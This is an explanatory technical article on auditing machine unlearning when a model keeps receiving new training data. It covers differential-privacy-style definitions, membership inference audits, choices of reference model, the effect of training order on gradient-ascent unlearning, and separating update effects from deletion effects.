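# Verifying unlearning when the training data keeps changing

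## What must be verified when a model keeps being retrained?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training records from a trained machine-learning model. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015, and most of the early work responded to privacy law, under which a person may ask a company to delete data it has already used to train a model. Verification is checking that the removal worked. Most research on unlearning assumes that the model's training has ended, but the owners of many models in use keep adding data and training further. New deletion requests arrive in between, so by the time anyone checks a removal, the model may have changed for unrelated reasons.

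### Training, deletion and the definition of unlearning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. A network that classifies images takes a picture and returns a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label, which is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training works through the records in small random batches and, after each batch, moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. Fine-tuning is the same process started from the weights of an existing model, usually on a smaller and newer set of records. An update is a round of training that adds new records to a model already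 in use, usually by fine-tuning.

Deleting a person's record from a database doesn't remove what the record contributed to a trained model's weights. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a face-recognition system. Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, but it sets no test that a trained model must pass. European data-protection authorities, in the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), advise organisations to verify erasure and be able to demonstrate it, though this advice concerns back-ups.

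The forget set, $F$, contains the records whose influence must be removed, and the retain set, $D \setminus F$, contains the rest of the original training data, $D$. Exact unlearning yields a model with the same distribution as one trained without the forget set. The definition compares distributions because training starts from random weights and shuffles the batches at random, so the same data give a slightly different model on every run. The simplest exact method is to retrain from scratch on the retain set. Another method takes less compute by splitting the data into shards in advance and training a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only the sub-model whose shard held the record. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, which takes less compute than exact unlearning and aims for a similar result.

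To say how close, researchers borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a program's output can depend on any one record. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual form, due to Seth Neel and colleagues. Write $\mathrm{Train}(D)$ for the random model that training on $D$ produces, and $U$ for the model that the unlearning method makes out of $\mathrm{Train}(D)$, given $F$ and $D$. The method achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every dataset $D$, every forget set $F$ and every set $R$ of possible models,

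$$\Pr[\mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F) \in R] + \delta$$

The definition applies to any property a model might have, such as labelling a certain photograph correctly. The unlearning method must produce models with that property about as often as retraining without the forget set does. The number $\varepsilon$ bounds the ratio between the two frequencies, and $\delta$ allows a small extra difference. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and 20% of retrained models have the property, then between roughly 17.2% and 23.1% of unlearned models must have it too. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two methods must produce the same distribution of models, and the unlearning is exact. Because the definition concerns frequencies over many runs, a single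 unlearned model can neither satisfy nor violate it, which is awkward for an auditor who usually has only one model to examine.

A model that still answers correctly on a forgotten record has not necessarily failed, either. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a forget set of two circles and a star. Plenty of other circles remain in the training data, so a model that never saw those two still recognises them; few other stars remain, so it gets the star wrong. What has to disappear is only the knowledge that the model owes to the forget set itself. Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score measures this for a single record with input $x$ and label $y$:

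$$\mathrm{mem}(x, y) = \Pr[\text{model trained with the record predicts } y] - \Pr[\text{model trained without it predicts } y]$$

A picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because hardly any model would call it a chair without having trained on it. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero, and deleting it may not observably change the model's prediction for it. Triantafillou and colleagues would call all of this "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the wider aim of removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set holds only samples. A person's deletion request calls for untraining, the narrower aim.

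### A dataset with a history

When data come and go in rounds, a deletion applies to one moment in a longer history. Let $D_t$ be the training data after round $t$, $F_t$ the records deleted in that round and $A_t$ the records added. Then

$$D_t = (D_{t-1} - F_t) + A_t$$

A company that starts with 50,000 records has 55,000 after adding 5,000 in round 1, and 54,500 after deleting 500 in round 2. $F_t$ is empty in a routine update.

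The equation tracks changes to the data, but changes to the model are harder to track. Suppose a record arrives in round 3 and its owner asks for deletion in round 8. The updates in rounds 4 to 7 all started from weights that the record had helped shape, so each was slightly different from what it would have been without the record. Subtracting the record's round 3 update leaves those later differences in place. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for methods that log every training step and later subtract the ones that involved the deleted data.

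*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) treats deletion as a change to the past. Deletion removes one operation from the middle of a history in which order matters, and all later answers should reflect the revised history. Each addition has a time stamp, so (add, $x$) adds a record $x$, and (del, $t$, $x$) cancels an addition of $x$ made in round $t$. The following short example from the paper uses two possible records, $a$ and $b$.

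| Round | Operation | Data afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | add $a$ | $a$ from round 1 |
| 2 | add $b$ twice | $a$ from round 1; two copies of $b$ from round 2 |
| 3 | delete a $b$ from round 2 | $a$ from round 1; one copy of $b$ from round 2 |
| 4 | delete a $b$ from round 1 | no change, since no $b$ arrived in round 1 |
| 5 | delete a $b$ from round 2 | $a$ from round 1 |
| 6 | delete a $b$ from round 2 | no change, since no copy is left |

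After round 3, the operator has correctly carried out a deletion of $b$, but $b$ is still in the training data. A test for whether the model has learned from $b$ should therefore be positive, and an auditor would be wrong to read that result as a failed deletion. Kaplan and colleagues require the system's answers to have the same distribution as if $a$ alone had ever arrived, but only from round 5 onward. In practice, the same item can arrive twice when two customers upload the same photograph, or when an update brings back a web page that an earlier collection already contained. Before testing, an auditor has to know whether the request covers one copy or all of them, and which copies the current data still hold.

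The order of additions and deletions within a round needs the same care. Kaplan and colleagues process additions first, so a deletion can remove a record that arrived in the same round. The equation above removes $F_t$ before adding $A_t$, so a record in both stays in the data. Either order works as long as the auditor and the model's owner use the same one.

### Three cases

Three situations cover most of what can happen to a deletion in a changing model.

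In a *recent-data deletion*, the forget set comes from the model's most recent update, so $F_t$ is part of $A_{t-1}$. Wang and colleagues tested this case with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They added 5,000 images from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same classes and partly different sources, fine-tuned the classifier on the enlarged dataset, and then unlearned 500 of the new images. An auditor has to establish that the model has lost what it learned from those 500 images, even though it should keep what it learned from the other 4,500.

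In a *mixed release*, the owner deletes $F_t$, trains on $A_t$ and publishes one new model. Comparing the old and new models shows only the combined effect of both changes. If the loss on a deleted record has risen, either the deletion or the new data may have caused it, because training on new data can change the weights in ways that raise the loss on older records even without any deletion.

In *later fine-tuning*, one or more routine updates follow the deletion. Even if the model passed an audit on the day of the deletion, that result may not hold after the updates. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) addresses this in its definition, which requires that once the learner has processed a deletion, all its later outputs be statistically indistinguishable from those of a model trained without the deleted record.

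### Membership inference

Most audits of single records rely on membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour on a record to judge whether the record was in its training data. Privacy researchers developed it as an attack. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set (a member) or a fresh record from the same population (a non-member). The attacker must say which it is. Attacks generally compute a score for the record and classify it as a member when the score exceeds a threshold.

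The attack's true positive rate is the share of members that it labels as members, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

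The simplest score is the loss, since models tend to have lower loss on records they trained on. Carlini and colleagues used it to guess which images a CIFAR-10 classifier had trained on, and the guesses were right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the guesses should be most reliable, they were right only 48% of the time. Some images are easy, and a model has low loss on them whether or not it trained on them.

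Shadow models correct for how easily a record can be predicted without training on it. An attacker or auditor trains some of these models with a given record (IN models) and others without it (OUT models) to learn how models behave in each case. Suppose the model under test gives the correct label of a picture a probability of 0.99. That is strong evidence that the picture was in its training data if OUT models give 0.3, but it means little if they also give 0.99.

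How well even a good attack works depends on the model it targets. With 256 shadow models, Carlini and colleagues' method reached an AUC of 0.925 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.72 on CIFAR-10. Both classifiers fitted their training data perfectly, but the CIFAR-100 classifier was 60% accurate on new images and the CIFAR-10 classifier was 90% accurate. The better a model does on unseen records, the less its behaviour on them differs from its behaviour on training records.

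When a membership test is used to audit unlearning, the desired result for a forgotten record is "non-member". A false positive means that the auditor accuses an owner who deleted the record properly, while a false negative on a forgotten record means that a failed deletion goes undetected. The meaning of the AUC depends on which records the auditor compares. If the auditor compares retained records with records known to be fully removed, a high AUC shows that the audit can tell them apart. If the auditor compares the forget set with similar records that the model never saw, a successful deletion should bring the AUC down to about 0.5. A weak audit also gives about 0.5, so this result is evidence of deletion only if the same audit detected the records before their deletion.

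Researchers disagree about which metric to report. Carlini and colleagues reject the AUC for measuring privacy attacks because it averages over high false positive rates at which no attacker would operate. They ask instead for the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Wang and colleagues prefer the full AUC for unlearning. In their setting the true positives are retained records, so a high true positive rate may show only that the audit identifies many retained records, not whether the method removed a particular forgotten record properly. Their objection seems right for judging how well an audit separates retained records from forgotten ones, though an average over all forgotten records can still hide one that was badly removed.

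### Three meanings of "online"

The literature on these questions uses "online" in three unrelated senses, and a changing model brings all three together.

In learning theory, the word describes learning from a stream of data. Hu and colleagues study a learner that receives one piece of data at a time, updates its model after each, and may receive deletion requests between updates. They focus on methods in which each new model depends only on the previous model and the newest data, so earlier data can affect the new model only through the previous model's weights.

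In the attack literature, an online attack trains new IN models for each record, or batch of records, that it judges. Carlini and colleagues introduced this usage along with an offline attack, which trains only OUT models, before it knows which records it will judge. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) uses both names. The two attacks differ mostly in computing time. Carlini and colleagues took six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model, so training 256 of them one after another takes over 25 hours, and the online attack can need new models for a new batch of queries. The offline attack was somewhat less accurate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was at most 20% lower than that of the best online attack with the same number of shadow models.

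Wang and colleagues use "online" in yet another way. In their sense, an online audit uses an IN model, often the model from before the deletion, and an offline audit uses only OUT models. They train no new IN models, because an audit that takes more compute than retraining defeats the purpose of unlearning. The model from before the deletion has already seen every record in the forget set, so it can serve as an IN model without further training. This causes a problem when the data keep changing, because in a mixed release the old model differs from the new one in everything the update added as well as in the forget set.

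## What should the model be compared with after several rounds of training?

An auditor who can train a reference model, which is a model trained without the forget set, can see how a correctly unlearned model should behave. If the original model was trained in a single run, the auditor repeats that run on the retain set. If it was trained in several rounds, the auditor might choose among at least three procedures to repeat, and these can produce different models even when the deletion was perfect.

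The *scratch reference* comes from one new training run on all the current data, $D_t$, mixed together. The *replay reference* comes from repeating the model's training rounds in their original order without the forget set. The *fine-tuning reference* comes from repeating only the fine-tuning, starting from the base model and leaving out the forget set.

### A model with one weight

A very small model shows how these references can disagree. It has a single weight, $\theta$, and predicts $\theta x$ for an input $x$. It trains in stages, and each stage fits one record $(x, y)$ by minimising

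$$(\theta x - y)^2 + \mu(\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}})^2$$

The first term is the loss on the record. The second penalizes moving away from $\theta_{\text{prev}}$, the weight from the previous stage, and $\mu$ sets the penalty's strength. If $x = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, each stage moves the weight to the average of $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ and $y$.

Suppose stage A has $y = 1$, stage B has $y = 2$, and the weight starts at 0. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.5 and then to 1.25. Training on B and then A moves it to 1, where it stays. The two models were trained on the same data, but their weights differ by 0.25.

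The example now also includes a record F with $y = 4$, whose owner later asks for its deletion. In the table, the base model for the fine-tuning reference is the model after the first stage.

| Training history | Model before deletion | Scratch reference | Replay reference | Fine-tuning reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, F, B | 2.125 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| F, A, B | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

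Suppose the owner's method returns a weight of 1.25. This matches the replay reference, but an auditor using the scratch reference would find an error of 0.25, which comes from the order of A and B, not from F. In the second row, the base model has already learned from F, so repeating the later stages reproduces the model from before the deletion, and an owner who did nothing would pass.

### Costs and claims

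A scratch reference requires a full training run, which is usually impractical for a large language model. Matching it supports the claim that the audited model behaves like one freshly trained on the current data. This is a reasonable standard for a company that periodically rebuilds its model, but every effect of the model's training history then counts against the unlearning method.

A replay reference repeats the model's training without the forget set and changes nothing else, so it supports the narrower claim that the deletion undid those records' effect on this particular model. Bo Liu, Qiang Liu and Peter Stone set this target in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022) for models that learn one task after another. Hu, Duan and Zhang define "perfect retraining" the same way in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026). Each of their training stages penalises moving the weights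 away from their previous values, as in the one-weight model, and their reference runs the same stages over the remaining tasks in order.

Replaying a real training run takes preparation. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, fine-tuned language models of up to 2.8 billion weights while logging the records in each batch, the random seeds and the step sizes. To delete records, the replay started from a checkpoint saved before any of them had appeared and replaced each one with a dummy record that had no effect on the loss. With 5% of the records deleted, the replay of the largest model matched a separately run reference bit for bit. The match shows that the procedure is repeatable, but because the two runs shared most of their code, it could not reveal an error common to both.

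In all four deletion tests on a smaller model, leaving out the deleted records and regrouping the rest into new batches gave different weights from using dummy records. Abdullah X does not call either procedure wrong. Regrouping suits a comparison with an independently retrained model, and dummy records suit an audit of a logged training process. If training is to continue, the reference model must also have the same optimiser state. The optimiser is the part of the training program that uses past steps to set the next one, so two models with equal weights but different optimiser states can have different weights after the next update.

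The log for the 2.8-billion-weight model took up about 4 megabytes, whereas a single checkpoint took up 11 gigabytes. Computing time depends on where the deleted records appear in training. If $m$ of them are at random positions in one pass through the data, a replay repeats about $m/(m+1)$ of the run on average, which is half for one record and 95% for 20. Replaying the run after the 5% deletion took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. When the deleted records all came late in training, a replay on the smaller model needed 41% of the steps.

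A fine-tuning reference avoids repeating the base model's training, which usually takes by far the most compute. The benchmark TOFU, for example, fine-tunes a language model on facts about 200 invented authors, and the task is then to make the model forget some of them. Its reference is the same base model fine-tuned only on the other authors. This works because the invented facts can't have been in the base model's training data. With real data, the base model may have trained on another copy of the forgotten record, so a comparison with the reference supports a claim only about what the fine-tuning added.

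In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) accept retraining the matching stage as a substitute for retraining from scratch, as long as researchers state what it approximates and what it does not. They also accept the strongest checkpoint from before the forget set arrived. That checkpoint needs no retraining, but it lacks everything a changing model has learned since, so it is a poor guide to how the model should behave on newer data.

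### Variation between reference models

Whichever procedure an auditor chooses, it can produce different reference models depending on the randomness in training. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to language models with up to 1.7 billion weights, then built references by replaying the same training stream without the forget set. When they rebuilt a reference with new randomness, the 90th percentile of the shift in its loss on a fact was 0.93, and ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 depending on the model family. A smaller difference between an unlearned model and a single reference is therefore weak evidence of a bad deletion. Auditors can measure the same kind of chance variation with null refits, which repeat the original training with new randomness.

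The model under audit also varies from one training run to another. Some unlearning methods always return the same result from the same trained model, so rerunning them doesn't show this variation. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) therefore recommends averaging results over several separately trained models.

Yang and Yeung also ran the tests they had designed for unlearned models on their reference. One test allowed the loss on retained facts to rise by at most 0.5. The reference passed that test in only 11 of 45 combinations of model and random seed, and it passed all the tests in only one. An auditor who applied those limits without checking them first would have rejected nearly every correctly retrained model.

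A comparison with a reference should also include wordings that neither the training nor the unlearning used. Some unlearned models looked close to the reference on the wordings used in training, but on new paraphrases of the forgotten facts their loss was on average 2.82 lower than the level for facts never learned, so they still held much of the knowledge.

### Why training order can defeat an unlearning method

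Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, asked whether a cheap unlearning method can reach the retrained model without knowing the order of training. They define retrain equivalence through the average squared difference between two models' predictions on $m$ test records:

$$d(\theta_u, \theta_r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \|\mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u, x_i) - \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r, x_i)\|^2$$

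Retrain equivalence holds if the distance $d(\theta_u, \theta_r)$ between the unlearned model $\theta_u$ and the retrained model $\theta_r$ is at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. Unlike the $\varepsilon$ in $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning, this one limits the distance between two particular models.

The result concerns *local* unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient gives the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest. Local methods are popular because the compute they need does not grow with the amount of retained data. The simplest is gradient ascent, which moves the weights along the gradient to increase the loss on the forget set.

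Yu and colleagues proved their theorem for linear regression with more weights than records. Training has two stages of ridge regression, the many-weight version of the staged training above, and the two models $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ go through the stages in opposite orders. Both then unlearn the same $k$ records by gradient ascent. The matrix $X_U$ holds the inputs of those records, one per row, and $\eta$ is the step size. For data drawn from continuous distributions, with linearly independent forget inputs and at least $k$ test records, after enough steps $t$,

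$$d\left(\theta_{AB}^{(t)}, \theta_{BA}^{(t)}\right) \ge \frac{\sigma_U^2\,\|P_U \Delta\theta_0\|^2}{4m}\,(1 + \rho_\star)^{2t}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\Delta\theta_0 = \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}$ is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning.
- $P_U$ projects a vector onto the span of the forget inputs, the only directions in which gradient ascent moves the weights. $P_U\Delta\theta_0$ is the part of the starting difference in those directions.
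- $\rho_\star$ is an average growth rate per step. It is $\langle v, M_U v\rangle / \|v\|^2$, where $v = P_U\Delta\theta_0$ and $M_U = \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U$.
- $\sigma_U$ measures how strongly a difference in those directions shows up on the test records. It is the smallest non-zero singular value of $X_{\text{test}}P_U$, where $X_{\text{test}}$ holds the test inputs.

The proof tracks how the difference between the two models changes in one step. Each model adds a gradient that depends on its own weights and on the forget labels. The labels are the same for both models, so the label terms cancel on subtraction, which leaves $\Delta\theta_t = (I + M_U)\,\Delta\theta_{t-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The part of the difference outside the forget directions stays fixed, and the part inside them grows at every step. "Enough steps" means enough for the growing part to outweigh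 the fixed part. Yu and colleagues also show that, with probability one, the growing part does not start at zero.

If both models were within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, the distance $d$ between them would be at most $4\varepsilon$. So if the lower bound on $d$ exceeds $4\varepsilon$, at least one of them must have failed.

Suppose the owner of the one-weight model has to forget stage B's record, $x = 1$, $y = 2$. Only A remains, so retraining gives 0.5 whatever the original order was. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient ascent adds $0.2(\theta - 2)$ to the weight, so the gap between the two models grows by a factor of 1.2.

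| Steps | Trained A then B | Trained B then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.52 |
| 10 | −2.64 | −4.19 | 1.55 |

The model trained first on B passes 0.5 soon after the second step, and the other passes it just before the fourth. The right moment to stop therefore depends on the training order. A *path-oblivious* method receives the weights and the forget set but not the training history, so it cannot determine when to stop.

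In the same example, both models are within 0.25 of the correct weight after three steps, so an auditor with that tolerance would pass both. The theorem allows this because it rules out success for both models only after enough steps, and by then gradient ascent may have ruined both anyway. The recursion enlarges any starting gap in the forget directions, including one caused by a different random seed rather than a different training order.

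The argument also assumes that both training histories share one retrained target. With replay references, two models that learned the retained data in different orders can have different targets, so a gap between the models is not in itself a failure. The conclusion still holds for long runs, because the targets stay fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing.

### The language-model experiments

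Unlearning in practice usually stops after a few steps, so Yu and colleagues tested whether the order of training matters that early. They fine-tuned three Llama and two Qwen base models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. Each went through four stages: following instructions, the TOFU facts, mathematical reasoning, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set, and their stage came first, second, third or last while the other three kept the same order. A replay without the refusals would therefore give all four versions of a model the same history, so differences between the versions can't come from different targets.

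The team ran three local methods for one pass over the forget set: gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and SimNPO. NPO makes weaker updates as the forgotten answer becomes less likely than it was under the starting model, while SimNPO omits the comparison with that model. The team measured forgetting by how much the average log probability of the refusal and 20 rewordings fell.

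Forgetting was usually slowest when the refusals had been the last thing the model learned, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-weight Llama, the score was 14.9 when the refusals came first and 2.9 when they came last. Under gradient ascent and NPO, the last position had the lowest score for all five models. The SimNPO scores are less regular:

| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
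|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.05 | 1.79 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Second | 1.47 | 1.65 | 0.34 | 3.56 | 0.64 |
| Third | 1.47 | 1.73 | 0.53 | 2.94 | 1.97 |
| Last | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.89 | 0.99 |

Yu and colleagues acknowledge one exception to the recency effect, in the smaller Qwen model, but the larger Qwen model also has one. The last position was slowest in the other 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In two of those 13, gradient ascent and NPO on the larger Qwen model, the score was −0.86, so the refusals became more likely during the attempt to remove them.

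The order of training also affected abilities that nobody had asked to remove. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the change in accuracy after unlearning differed by 24 to 26 percentage points between versions of the 13-billion-weight Llama, and by 27 to 44 points between versions of the larger Qwen model. Every version of the 13-billion-weight Llama gained accuracy, by 12 to 37 points, although Yu and colleagues describe the differences for both models as differences in how much accuracy was lost. For the 8-billion-weight Llama under SimNPO, the change differed by only 6 points between versions.

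Fine-tuning one 8-billion-weight model through all four stages took about 12 hours on four high-end processors, and most results come from a single random seed. The team repeated the experiment with four seeds for the smaller Qwen model. Models with the same training order stayed close together for the first few steps and then drifted apart, as the recursion predicts for any small starting difference. The recency effect also persisted for that model under a different step-size schedule. When several step sizes were tested, the effect appeared at all of them for Qwen but only at the larger ones for Llama.

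A smaller experiment tested whether unlearning one answer also affects others. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned two wordings of an unsafe answer and one refusal, in each of the six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the unsafe wordings. In the two orders where the model had learned this target wording first, the other unsafe wording also became unlikely. In the other four, only the target wording did.

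These experiments show that identical unlearning steps have different effects on models with different histories. Yu and colleagues compared the models with each other and not with a retrained reference, so the results do not show how far any model ended from a correct deletion. For an audit, the recency effect matters most when the owner has to delete records from the latest update, because a method that looked reliable on older data may be much less effective on those records.

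### Methods outside the result

The impossibility result applies to methods that are local and do not use the training history. Yu and colleagues exclude from it methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training, or carry a formal certificate. For example, the result does not cover replay from logged batches or the certified methods of Hu, Duan and Zhang, which track the sequence of tasks and add noise to the published model.

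An owner can also use the training history without repeating the training. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (*Revisiting the Past*, 2025) start from a checkpoint saved before the model saw the forget set. They fine-tune it on the forget set, record the change in its weights, and subtract a multiple of that change from the current model. The computation required grows with the size of the forget set, not the whole training set. On TOFU and on a second benchmark, which tests whether a model recovers facts that false documents had overwritten, this method came closer than existing methods to matching models trained without the forget set.

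In the one-weight model, this method is exact if B came last. The checkpoint has weight 0.5, training on B adds 0.75, and subtracting 0.75 from 1.25 returns 0.5. If B came first, training on B adds 1.00 to a checkpoint of 0, but the later stage has since halved that effect, so the owner must subtract only half the recorded change. A checkpoint therefore helps, but how much of the recorded change to subtract depends on the training that followed.

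### Keeping or replacing the standard

Yu and colleagues conclude that when training happens in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: independence from the training history, use of forget-set gradients alone, and retrain equivalence. Because using retained data at scale takes a lot of resources and training histories are often unavailable, they call for rethinking what unlearning should achieve.

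*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proposes a new target for a different reason. A model with more weights than it needs can fit its training data in many ways, so fitting the retained data is too weak a criterion for successful unlearning. For example, suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and is trained on a retained record with input $(1, 0)$ and label 1 and a forgotten record with input $(0, 1)$ and label 5. The trained weights $(1, 5)$ fit the retained record perfectly but still contain the forgotten label. Gradient ascent on the forget set can't remove it, because the loss gradient there is zero when the model fits every record exactly.

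Block and colleagues therefore define the target as the simplest model that fits the retained data. If simplicity means small weights, the answer here is $(1, 0)$. When there is only one simplest model, this target does not depend on the order of training, which is useful for a model with a long history. But the target may differ from anything the owner's usual training would have produced, and Block and colleagues' method for approaching it needs gradients from retained data.

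Yoon and colleagues would keep retraining as the standard and reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that try to match its result. They argue that a deletion claim means the same thing even if nobody can retrain the largest models. In their view, researchers without a retrained model should justify a substitute or make a different claim, such as that the model no longer reveals certain content. Without a reference, a model that refuses every question about the forget set gets a perfect score, although a retrained model might answer some of those questions using what it learned from other sources.

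Another objection is that a retrained model may be the wrong target, since it might invent answers where it now lacks evidence, or repeat the deleted information from another copy still in the training data. Yoon and colleagues answer that both are proper results of removing a particular set of records, and that an owner who wants the model to decline to answer has a different goal.

Similar scores do not show that an unlearning method has reached the same solution as retraining. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports a test that moves in a straight line from a retrained model's weights to an unlearned model's and measures performance along the way. For most methods, the measures of forgetting did not change smoothly, even when the two models were about equally useful. The paper takes this as a sign that the two models work differently inside.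 The result would be stronger evidence against the unlearning methods if the same measures changed smoothly between two independently retrained models.

For personal data, the case for keeping retraining as the standard seems stronger. A person who asks for deletion wants the effect of their records gone, and if one class of low-compute methods fails to remove it, that is a reason to doubt those methods rather than the standard. When training happens in stages, though, "retrained without the data" is incomplete until someone specifies the retraining procedure. For a model that keeps changing, the replay reference fits a deletion request most closely. A fine-tuning reference can stand in for it if the forgotten records entered during fine-tuning and the base model had not already learned from them.

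## How can the effect of an update be separated from the effect of a deletion?

A replay reference shows how a model should behave after a correct deletion. When a release combines deletions with new training data, the auditor also has to work out how much of any rise in loss on the deleted records comes from the deletion and how much from training on the new records.

### Why an update can look like a deletion

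Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning during later training. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), training on new data without any safeguard makes a model's predictions on old data substantially worse. A penalty for changing those predictions can prevent much of this, so how much the model forgets depends on how the owner runs the update.

The effect of an update also differs between records. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight language model on chemistry texts after it had learned to follow instructions. They deleted nothing, yet the model partly forgot its instruction examples. The loss rose more on examples that the original base model had predicted poorly than on familiar ones, even among examples with nearly equal loss just before the chemistry training.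 Two records with the same loss can therefore respond differently to the same update, so an auditor can't correct for the update by subtracting a fixed amount from every record's loss.

An update's side effects also depend on the new data. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned language models on one new task at a time and measured how much each model forgot of each earlier example. The amounts followed a few simple patterns across tasks and examples, which let them predict which examples a model would forget after learning an unseen task. An auditor who has measured the side effects of one update therefore can't assume that an update on different data will have the same ones.

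General damage to a model can also look like deletion. If an owner runs gradient ascent for too long, the model becomes bad at everything, including the forget set. A membership test then cannot distinguish forgotten records from records the model never saw, because the model does equally badly on both, and the AUC falls to about 0.5. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that alternately learn and unlearn, warns that chance-level scores do not by themselves prove unlearning. It adds measures to catch methods that match a retrained model on the forget set only by damaging the model indiscriminately.

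### Four models instead of two

To separate the two changes, an auditor can use a two-by-two design, which has one model for each combination of update or no update and deletion or no deletion. Let $L_{ud}$ be a model's mean loss on the forget set, where $u$ is 1 if the model had the update and $d$ is 1 if it had the deletion. The old model has loss $L_{00}$ and the mixed release has loss $L_{11}$. The raw change between them splits into two parts:

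$$L_{11} - L_{00} = \underbrace{(L_{10} - L_{00})}_{\text{update}} + \underbrace{(L_{11} - L_{10})}_{\text{deletion, given the update}}$$

The split can also go through the model that had only the deletion:

$$L_{11} - L_{00} = \underbrace{(L_{01} - L_{00})}_{\text{deletion, without the update}} + \underbrace{(L_{11} - L_{01})}_{\text{update, given the deletion}}$$

The two versions of the deletion effect need not agree. Their difference is the interaction:

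$$I = (L_{11} - L_{10}) - (L_{01} - L_{00}) = L_{11} - L_{10} - L_{01} + L_{00}$$

If $I$ is zero, the update raises the loss by the same amount with or without the deletion, so the two effects add. The invented losses below give a small negative interaction.

| | No deletion | Deletion | Effect of the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.80 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| Update | 1.95 | 2.30 | 0.35 |
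| Effect of the update | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

The raw change in loss is 0.50, of which the update accounts for 0.15 and the deletion for 0.35. Without the update, the deletion would have raised the loss by 0.40, so the interaction is −0.05. For a mixed release, 0.35 is the more relevant figure because it is the difference in loss between the published model and one that had the same update but no deletion. The 0.40 applies to an unreleased model that had the deletion but not the update.

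Suppose the owner had skipped the deletion and published the update-only model, which has a loss of 1.95 on the records that should have been deleted. An auditor who had only the old model for comparison would see that the loss had risen by 0.15 and might mistake this for a partial deletion. Comparing the release with the update-only model would show no deletion effect.

To tell whether a deletion effect of 0.35 reflects a complete deletion, the auditor also needs a reference model that was never trained on the forget set and then went through the same update. If that reference has a loss of 2.30, the released model matches it. If it has a loss of 2.60, a full deletion would have raised the loss by 0.65 above the update-only model, and the owner's deletion raised it by only 0.35, or 54% of that.

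The update-only model requires one extra run of the update, which usually takes far less computing than retraining, but the run has to resemble the real update closely. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a bound on how much a model can forget in one training step. The bound is proportional to the step size and to the square root of the loss on the current batch, so new data with four times the loss would double it. A control run on easier data or with smaller steps may therefore understate the real update's effect. The safest control uses the same new records, batches, step sizes and order of stages as the release, since training order alone can change the result.

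### The design in practice

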